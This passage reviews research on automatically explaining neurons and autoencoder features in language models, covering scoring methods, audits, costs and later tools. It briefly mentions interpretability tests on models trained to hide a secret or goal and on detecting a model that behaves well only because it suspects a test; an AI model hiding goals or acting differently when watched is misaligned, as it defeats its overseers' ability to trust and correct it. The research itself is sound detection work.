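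Even in the top 0.6% of explanations, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the words that fit an explanation did not fire the neuron, and half of the strings that fired the neuron did not fit the explanation. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and explanations had an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations did contain real information. Explanations about form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

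Within this group, GPT-4's score did not help identify the better explanations. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 300. However, all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, so the score might still separate an explanation at 0.2 from one at 0.9.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing, however weak. This cutoff makes high precision easier to reach, since a faint response to a matching word counts as a success, but it makes high recall harder, since an explanation also has to cover faint responses that OpenAI's 0-to-10 scale may round down to 0.

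Some of the errors follow a pattern. The "days of the week" neuron also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it tended to miss days that did not follow "on". Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each word for "small" with its opposite, as in "a drastic impact" for "a negligible impact", the neuron fired about as strongly. They found at least six such cases among 100 explanations they inspected for this kind of error. In most of the others, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to its explanation, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

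The researchers also tried groups of neurons. They trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of several neurons' activations plus a constant, to predict whether a text fits an explanation. These are the average F1 scores:

| Neurons used | One neuron, no probe | Probe, 1 neuron | Probe, 2 | Probe, 4 | Probe, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the most similar explanations | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
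| Random neurons from a layer | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by their explanations was hardly better than choosing 16 at random. Information about a concept such as days or colours seems to be spread so widely that a trained probe can recover much of it from almost any handful of neurons.

### Why a high score can hide these errors

Huang and colleagues show with an invented case how a poor explanation can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator will predict firing on both years. All five of the strongest excerpts contain "2000", so those predictions will be right. If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is:

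1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

In the other 99.5% of cases the score is perfect, assuming that "2001" doesn't appear next to "2000" in the strong excerpts. A sample would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of including at least one "2001". A test that generates its sentences from the explanation finds the problem at once, because about half of those sentences will contain "2001" and precision will be about 0.50.

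Oikarinen and colleagues found that rarity is also the main reason top-and-random correlation so often fails to fall when a label becomes too broad. Their check doubled the number of inputs labeled with a concept by adding wrong labels to random inputs. If a concept appears in one input in 10,000, this mislabels only one more input in 10,000. The study's top-and-random sets had 25 random inputs, so about 99.75% of the sets would contain no wrong label. OpenAI's sets had only five random excerpts. The researchers also tested the measures on neurons with known meanings, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. They scored how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88 and the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

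They conclude that top-and-random sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among high-scoring explanations. The sampling accounts well for the low precision but less well for the low recall. High-scoring explanations may have low recall partly because correlation gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose that, in ten 64-token excerpts, a neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens that fit its explanation and an activation of 1 on 20 tokens that don't. A simulator that predicts only the five strong tokens gets a correlation of 0.98, although the explanation covers just a fifth of the tokens on which the neuron fires. How serious this error is depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's output, which neither correlation nor recall measures.

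Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit. A test that uses only generated text for the concept usually treats all other text as examples without it, although some of that text may contain the concept too. This favours labels that are too narrow. F1 passed the checks Oikarinen and colleagues ran, although passing doesn't prove that a measure is good.

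### Does changing the neuron change the answer?

To test whether a neuron also affects the model's answers, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which transfer a neuron's activation from one text to another.

For example, a neuron might have the explanation "years", and the model might complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers first run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the 2023 prompt again with the neuron set to the recorded value and the rest of the model running as usual. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to "2001". If the answer is still "2024", the model got the year from somewhere else.

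The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which this works:

IIA = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*(*b*, *n* = *n*(*q*)) = *y*(*q*)]

- *b* is the prompt that the model is answering, and *q* is the prompt that supplies the activation.
- *n*(*q*) is the neuron's activation on *q*.
- *y*(*q*) is the model's normal answer to *q*, and *y*(*b*, *n* = *n*(*q*)) is its answer to *b* after the swap.
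- The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.
- *N* is the number of pairs, which was 256 for each task.

OpenAI's ablation score also measures an effect on output, but only its size, while the interchange test checks whether the output changes to a particular new answer. The researchers used only tasks that GPT-2 XL already performed perfectly, so a wrong answer could not come from a lack of ability.

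They chose six concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the explanations: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plural endings. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb to the past tense or naming a country's capital. They swapped single neurons and groups ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They chose each group at random, by the GPT-4 score of explanations that matched the concept, or by how well activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts.

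Groups chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random groups but far worse than groups chosen by token correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that 20% is still about 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, the researchers found effects only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as the neuron's explanation would imply.

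On most of these tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would therefore work about as well as choosing at random. Two features of the design weaken this result. Token correlation had an advantage because the researchers calculated it on the test prompts. Some concepts were also too rare to test the explanations fairly. Only 0.3% of explanations mention time expressions, which is about 19 neurons in an average layer. The smallest group contained 64 neurons, so most of them must have had explanations about something else. The case against the explanations rests mainly on verbs and locations, which 9% and 4% of explanations mention, respectively.

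### How far the replies go

OpenAI hadn't claimed that its explanations met the standard used in the interchange test, since Bills and colleagues had warned that the explanations left out both the causes and the effects of a neuron's activity.

That is a fair reply to the second test but a weak one to the first, which examined the link between text and activation that the explanations were supposed to describe. OpenAI could add that a score of 0.8 covered only "top-activating behavior", and that short sentences written by GPT-3.5 differ from the web pages on which it calculated the scores. That difference might explain some of the low precision, but not the low recall, because the strings that fired the neurons came from existing text. The reply also doesn't help with the project's long-term purpose, because someone looking for the neurons behind dishonest answers needs to know which ones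 affect the answers.

Another defence is that a single neuron is too small to have a visible effect. Shilov and colleagues' work on the word "an" supports this, since switching off one of the six neurons they found did almost nothing. Later work by Arora and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the audit, supports it too. They studied subject-verb agreement and questions that require two steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

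These findings explain why Huang and colleagues saw no effect when they swapped single neurons, but they don't explain the results for groups. Neurons chosen by token correlation had a much larger effect than the same number chosen by explanation, so the groups were large enough, but choosing by explanation had selected the wrong neurons. Arora and colleagues found their groups by calculating each neuron's influence on the output, without reading any explanations. Their success is good evidence for neurons as a unit of study, but it doesn't support choosing them by their explanations.

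### Telling a bad description from a bad unit

A low F1 score doesn't show whether somebody could fix the problem by writing a better phrase. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried to separate the two cases by giving each description four scores:

- **Clarity** compares the unit's activations on text that a language model writes from the description with its activations on random text. It is |2*P* − 1|, where *P* is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the unit more. If *P* is 0.9, clarity is 0.8.
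- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison on existing text, after a language model has rated whether each sample contains the concept.
- **Purity** uses the same rated samples to measure whether the unit's strong activations occur only on the concept. It averages precision over all possible cutoffs.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept. It is (*R*max − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀), where *R*₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept with the unit switched off and *R*max is the highest share at any setting. A rise from 10% to 25% gives 0.17. If there is no rise, the score is 0.

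One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Its clarity was low because sentences about ordinary belts don't activate it. Its responsiveness and purity were high because the existing texts that activate it most contain the word. A more exact description would solve the problem, since the feature itself is fine. Another feature's description named its main concept correctly, but purity was low because the feature also fired strongly on other things. Puri and colleagues classify this feature as polysemantic.

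Low purity can also mean the description is too narrow. GPT-4 labeled one feature in Cunningham's work "the dollar sign symbol", but the feature also fired on "£" and "€", so it would have low purity under that label and much higher purity under "currency symbols". A person still has to read the other activating texts to decide whether they share a meaning.

Puri and colleagues also compared their scores with simulation scores, using descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. Huang and colleagues' audit found the same pattern in an older model. The model that wrote the Llama descriptions had been trained on descriptions with high simulation scores, which may have made the mismatch worse.

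For another model, Gemma-2-2B, they compared 1,000 neurons from one layer with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features from the same layer:

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The features had higher purity but lower clarity, so a purer unit can be harder to describe exactly. For example, "under someone's belt" has a single meaning, but an explainer can easily miss it.

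Features scored higher than neurons on faithfulness, but part of the gap may exist because the researchers changed features more strongly. They multiplied a neuron's current activation by various factors, which does little if the neuron is nearly inactive on the text. For features, they used multiples of the highest activation they had recorded. The measure also gives no credit to a neuron that suppresses a concept, and doesn't check whether the altered model still writes sensible text. Even for features, 0.17 is low. In a separate comparison, descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes reached 0.29, against 0.21 for those based on activating text.

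### Vague words and stricter languages

Huang and colleagues argue that English is part of the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations, or over 92,000, contain the phrase "related to". One neuron's explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean periods alone, in which case the first half is redundant, or any mark that ends a sentence, including a question mark.

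People handle such vagueness by asking what the speaker meant, which isn't practical with a file of 307,200 finished phrases. One could train explainers to use a restricted English with fixed meanings, but readers would then need training too. The researchers suggest that in that case it may be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

Vagueness probably didn't lower the F1 scores, since the team removed ambiguous sentences before calculating them. The label "small or minor changes" is wrong for a neuron that fires on "drastic", however one reads it. Vagueness matters more when people use an explanation, because two careful readers may expect the same neuron to fire on different text.

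Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, built a formal language for the purpose. It has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches any word in a category. Users can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict a match to a context such as politics. The part of the "days of the week" neuron's behaviour that depends on "on" might look like this:

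```
[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])
```

This states outright that the preceding word matters and that there are two kinds of match, both of which OpenAI's phrase leaves out.

The team had GPT-4o-mini describe autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 features per layer. The formal descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones, and they scored higher on clarity than English descriptions produced with OpenAI's prompt format in all three sets of features. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for OpenAI's format and 139 for a newer one. One long English description about years, times and numeric references became the symbol "54". The researchers also report that the formal language helped people in a user study build accurate ideas of what features do.

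A formal language therefore need not make explanations less accurate, though this one removes only some of the vagueness. Its structure is exact, but a category such as "internet platform" is still an English phrase, and somebody has to decide whether it includes an online shop. Full precision would require replacing every category with a list or a program, which would be hard for features that respond to a tone or a topic.

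### Predicting what a model will do

If descriptions of a model's internal units help explain its behaviour, they should help someone predict what it will do when the input changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with sparse autoencoder features, which are labelled by the same kind of automated process as the neurons in OpenAI's work.

The team, from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, first collected odd behaviours from models' responses to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called *randomNum(max, min)*. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When an investigating model renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had been causing it.

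The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the basic version, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In another, it could also make up to five requests, each covering up to 32 tokens, for the 15 most active autoencoder features on each token and their Neuronpedia labels. Two other versions used newer tools: activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and natural-language autoencoders (models trained to describe an activation in free text).

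None of the three tools helped. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the feature labels changed AUROC by −0.005. Across every setting the team tried, the tools' effects ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. The results were similar for a second subject model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight and found no improvement.

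Opus did use the information. In the *randomNum* case, a natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the true claims.

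The experiment provides little evidence about whether the labels were accurate. Even if a label described perfectly when a feature fires, Opus would still have to guess whether the feature affected the answer. The researchers also barred Opus from changing activations, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well an ideal tool could do, because some edits may have effects that no one could foresee without trying them.

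The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual goal. In those tests, the activations often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. Natural behaviours, however, usually depend on something in the prompt. In an accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers argues that the tools are most promising where editing the prompt is impractical, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The team still advises treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

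Huang and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's explanations might be useful for exploring hypotheses, even if they were too unreliable to confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested how useful the newer natural-language autoencoders are for this purpose. They took four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

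## Cheaper scoring methods and larger models

OpenAI's scoring missed many errors partly because it tested each explanation on only ten excerpts. Using a hundred would catch more, but simulating that many for every unit in a large model is expensive. In 2024, two groups reduced the cost. EleutherAI replaced simulation with simpler questions, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, kept simulation but trained a small model to do it.

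### Why simulation is expensive

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, estimated the dollar cost of scoring one explanation on 100 short texts. The figures date from about 2024.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
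|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation in a single pass | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Companies that sell the best closed models don't provide the token probabilities that the single-pass method needs, so anyone using such a model has to make it write out a prediction for every token. That costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Even the single-pass method costs at least five times as much as they do, although a provider might discount the 83% of its input that is repeated.

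Detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no questions instead. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on almost every token, so predicting either zero or the feature's average strength captures most of the variation in its activations, and a yes-or-no question loses little information. Such questions suit GPT-2 neurons less well, because the neurons are rarely at exactly zero and someone has to choose the activation threshold that counts as firing.

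### Detection

In a detection test, the scorer reads an explanation and five short texts and decides which of the texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to find the token responsible. EleutherAI's July 2024 version used 70 texts per feature. Fifty activated the feature, with five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 were random texts that did not activate it.

The two groups differ in size, so EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, which gives them equal weight:

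balanced accuracy = ½ (*TP*/*P* + *TN*/*N*)

*P* is the number of activating texts, and *TP* is how many of them the scorer accepts. *N* is the number of non-activating texts, and *TN* is how many of them it rejects. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

Here is a made-up test of the explanation "days of the week", with the same ratio of activating to silent texts:

| Text | Does the feature activate? | Scorer's answer |
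|---|---|---|
| The bank closes early on Friday | Yes | Yes |
| The report is due on Monday | Yes | Yes |
| The market opens on Sunday | Yes | Yes |
| We fly home on Tuesday | Yes | Yes |
| She posted the photo on Facebook | Yes | No |
| Thursday was cold and wet | No | Yes |
| The soup needs more salt | No | No |

The scorer accepts four of the five activating texts and rejects one of the two silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (4/5 + 1/2) = 0.65. Its ordinary accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. A scorer that always answered "yes" would also get 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

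The Facebook text shows that the explanation is too narrow, and the Thursday text shows that it is also too broad. A real test would probably miss the second problem, because few random texts mention a day of the week. Replacing the Thursday text with another sentence like the one about soup would raise the score to 0.90.

Balanced accuracy can also make an explanation look more reliable than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose a feature activates on one text in 1,000, and the scorer accepts 90% of the activating texts and 1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.945. But out of 100,000 ordinary texts, it would accept 90 that activate the feature and 999 that don't, so only about 8% of the accepted texts would activate the feature.

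### Fuzzing

Detection would probably give a good score to the explanation "schedules and opening hours" for a feature that activates only on the names of days, since the two tend to appear in the same texts. Fuzzing is designed to catch this kind of error. A program marks some of the tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. Given "schedules and opening hours", the scorer would have little reason to prefer a mark on "Friday", where the feature activates, to one on "closes", where it doesn't.

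In EleutherAI's first version, all 70 texts activated the feature. The marks were on the activating tokens in 50 of them and on randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other 20. The formula is the same as for detection, with correctly marked texts as *P* and wrongly marked ones as *N*.

An explanation can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, about linking verbs in formal or descriptive text, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The explanation was specific enough for the scorer to recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but too vague to identify the texts that activate the feature.

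Fuzzing is also easier than simulation because the scorer only has to judge existing marks. For a feature that activates on web addresses, one explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer could tell marked links from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which parts of each link would activate the feature.

In the July 2024 tests, the scorer did very badly on wrongly marked texts, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it. Chen found in fuzzing data stored on Neuronpedia that the position of the marks can also give away the answer.

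### Testing with generated text

A third approach asks a language model to write text that fits the explanation, then measures whether the text activates the unit. SASC, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced, uses this test to choose between explanations. It first finds the three-word phrases that activate a unit most, and GPT-3 writes five candidate explanations from a sample of them. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit and ten that don't. The score is:

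score = (average of *f*(*T*⁺) − average of *f*(*T*⁻)) / *σ*

Here, *f* is the unit's response, *T*⁺ and *T*⁻ are the fitting and unrelated sentences, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to a large body of text. A score of 2 means fitting sentences raise the average response by two standard deviations.

Using the score to choose among explanations raised SASC's accuracy on artificial units with known topics from 75% to 88%. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the units' responses, it raised accuracy from 46% to 68%.

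However, an average can hide many failures. Suppose a feature activates on one text in 1,000, always with a strength of 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so an explanation would score about 3 even if only one of the ten sentences generated from it activated the feature. That is higher than the 1.77 average of SASC's explanations for units in the language model BERT. EleutherAI's version avoids this problem by counting how many of ten generated texts activate the feature. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations, and a significant fraction led to texts that didn't activate the feature.

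Like OpenAI's counterexamples, generated text can expose explanations that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would get a perfect score, because every sentence that fits it activates the feature. The explanation "the word 'stop'" should score lower, but only if the language model generates sentences that use the word in other ways, such as "bus stop".

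### Similar features as counterexamples

Bus stops might also come up in a test that uses texts from a similar feature. EleutherAI calls these features neighbours. The scorer gets the same question as in detection, and the formula is the same, but the silent texts are ones that activate a neighbour. To find neighbours, the researchers compared the features' output directions, the lists of numbers that the features contribute when they are active. They used cosine similarity:

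cos(*d*₁, *d*₂) = (*d*₁ · *d*₂) / (‖*d*₁‖ ‖*d*₂‖)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two directions, and neighbours are features for which the result is close to 1. If one neighbour activates on "bus stop", a scorer given the explanation "the word 'stop'" will accept many of the neighbour's texts, and the explanation's score will fall.

This test is stricter than detection with random texts, but it works only if a suitable neighbour exists. Similar features also often activate on the same text, and then the neighbour's text isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and put the results in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues cite later work showing that many explanations cannot distinguish between very similar features.

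### EleutherAI's pipeline

Paulo and colleagues ran their models and autoencoders over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature activated. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed afterwards. The same model did most of the scoring.

Explanations based on examples from the whole activation range scored higher on average than those based on only the strongest examples. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. With examples from the whole range, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples worked better. They produced an explanation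 about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the whole range produced a vague one about grammar that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

In the July 2024 results, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues later compared each test separately with simulation, using 800 explanations of features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The correlation was 0.74 for fuzzing but only 0.46 for detection. Fuzzing's higher correlation makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection is therefore a poor substitute for simulation, although it is a useful test of whether an explanation identifies the right texts.

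The team also tried two tests without yes-or-no questions. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation. It cost only about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.30 with simulation scores. Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation makes activating text easier for a language model to predict, and its correlation with simulation scores was 0.14. The researchers suggest using cheap methods like embedding scoring first, to find the features whose explanations need more work.

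A fifth test, intervention scoring, examines a feature's effect on what the model writes:

*S* = average of log *p*(*z* | altered text) − average of log *p*(*z* | normal text)

Here *z* is the explanation, and *p* is the probability a language model gives *z* after reading text that the subject model wrote with or without a change to the feature. One feature made Gemma use words about reputation, but no simple explanation fit the text that activated it. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so some of them may be easier to explain by their effect on the model's output.

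### What $1,300 pays for

EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million features from GPT-2 at July 2024 prices:

| Method | Total | Cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | About $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

The first and last rows differ in cost by a factor of roughly 150, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* attributes to detection scoring and open models. Switching from Claude to Llama accounts for a factor of about 6.5, so most of the saving comes from the change of scoring method.

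However, the low totals seem to cover very little testing. EleutherAI's price list for Claude gives $3,400 per million explanations and $2,540 per million tests, with only five texts per test. At those prices, one explanation and one test for each of the 1.5 million features would cost about $8,900, slightly more than the stated total. Testing each feature on 70 texts for detection and 70 for fuzzing would take 28 of these tests and about 13 times as much input. That would raise the cost with Llama to about $17,000, or 1.1 cents per feature.

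Later estimates by Paulo and colleagues support this higher figure, implying a cost of about 1.3 cents per feature for detection and fuzzing on 100 texts each. The comparison with earlier methods may still be fair, because the $200,000 figure probably assumes just as few texts. At EleutherAI's prices for Claude, simulating five texts for each feature would cost $144,000.

### Transluce's approach

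In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones. One neuron, for example, activates positively on mentions of the east and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest. The team therefore described each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones, for a total of 917,504 descriptions.

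The team relied on generating many descriptions and keeping the best:

1. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from OpenAI, read 10 to 20 of the texts that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. It did this many times, with different selections of texts.
2. A simulator predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the team kept the one with the highest correlation.
3. The team trained GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, so that it would write better ones from the start. This is called distillation.
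4. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each side of every neuron, and the simulator chose the best.

Five descriptions of one neuron show why this helps. The best mentioned word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The other four, including one about "specific terms related to technical information", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. Additional attempts bring diminishing improvements, but distillation reduces the number needed. The team estimated that the original GPT-4o mini would need 150 attempts to match 50 from the distilled version.

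Scoring so many descriptions with OpenAI's method would have been too slow, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator. It reads only the description and the text, without the worked examples and placeholders that make OpenAI's prompts long, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 at each token.

Writing the descriptions cost $15,951, and running the simulator cost $5,174. The total was about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron and 2.3 cents per description, in 2024 prices. These figures don't include training the models or finding the strongest texts. At 2.3 cents each, one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $7,000.

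The team then used descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train an even smaller explainer, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. This explainer scored higher than the trained GPT-4o mini but ran more slowly on the available hardware, so the published descriptions came from GPT-4o mini.

The scores should be read with some caution. On 100 random neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator, but 0.38 with a Llama 70B model that used OpenAI's method and wasn't trained for the task. Training makes a simulator better at its task, but as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, it could also teach the simulator connections between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise. Also, 20 of the 25 scoring texts for each neuron were among those that activated it most.

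### Clearer units, but many more of them

Transluce chose neurons partly to avoid the expense of training autoencoders. But autoencoder features are clearer, and in EleutherAI's tests they scored significantly higher than neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

The disadvantage of features is that there are so many of them. EleutherAI had 1.5 million to explain, about 40 times the number of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 (36,864). A model's architecture fixes its number of neurons, but researchers can choose any number of features. One set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features in each of 42 layers, or 5.5 million in total. Scoring them with detection and fuzzing on 100 texts each would cost about $70,000 at the 2024 price for Llama, and researchers often train several sets of autoencoders for the same model.

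Larger dictionaries also contain rarer features, which need more text. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in Gemma's larger dictionaries never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. In a dictionary with only 16,000 features per layer, about 10% activated fewer than 200 times. As features get more specific, random texts are less likely to contain near misses, so they become less useful for testing.

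Explaining every autoencoder feature would still not explain the whole model, because an autoencoder reproduces the model's activations imperfectly and the feature explanations don't cover the difference. Using neurons avoids this reconstruction error, which is one reason Arora and colleagues recommend trying them first.

### Work in 2026

Researchers now often compare autoencoders by testing a sample of features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 1,000 features and a form of detection in which the scorer picks out the four activating texts among eight. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses 100 features per method and has GPT-4o read each feature's strongest examples and rate how interpretable it is, without predicting anything about new text. This takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether the feature also activates on something else. *DECODE* (2026) covers all 16,384 features of one autoencoder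 and compares three explainers with three scores each, which gives nine scores per feature.

Other researchers try to produce explanations without collecting activating text. Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe their own features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), and found that tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to handle some new cases. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates explanations from a feature's output direction. It explained a feature that activates most on "forever" as "forever", while Neuronpedia's explanation was about lasting and eternal states.

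A third way to save money is to explain only the units that matter for a particular answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that only 10,700 to 31,100 features could have contributed to the difference between two versions of a prompt. Researchers can reduce the number much further by ranking units by influence. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the units that contributed most to an answer and the connections between them.

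In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe the features in attribution graphs and group those with similar meanings. This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of 585, or roughly 0.1 cents per feature in 2026 prices. When asked to pick a feature's description from ten, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

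Transluce's descriptions helped Arora and colleagues choose among neurons whose influence they had already measured. For one of their two-step questions, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used the descriptions to pick out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. One neuron's description was about the word "is" in references to state capitals. Changing that neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions they tested.

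Even 257 neurons are a lot for a person to interpret, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically grouped neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have similar effects on the answer. It then used Transluce's explainer and simulator to describe what each group responds to. It traced influence through the whole prompt because, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to account for a neuron's activity.

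Neurons remain harder to label than features. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to neurons, GPT-5 mini could place only 22% of them in a group, compared with 60% of transcoder features. But the neuron graphs were larger, so the number of grouped units per graph was similar (32 neurons and 27 features).

They also found that labels can score well without explaining how a model reaches its answer. Earlier research had shown that language models add numbers by working out the last digit exactly and, in parallel, estimating the size of the result. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 group labels described any such mechanism. Most described digits or symbols in the problem. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, GPT-5 mini, given a group's label, picked out one of that group's features from ten candidates 87% of the time.

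## When scores reflect the test instead of the explanation

Huang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations were wrong about when their neurons fire. Scores can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with the explanation, such as how researchers chose and arranged the test texts, or which texts happened to be in the sample. Some features get high scores even in models that have learned nothing.

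### Predicting activations without the explanations

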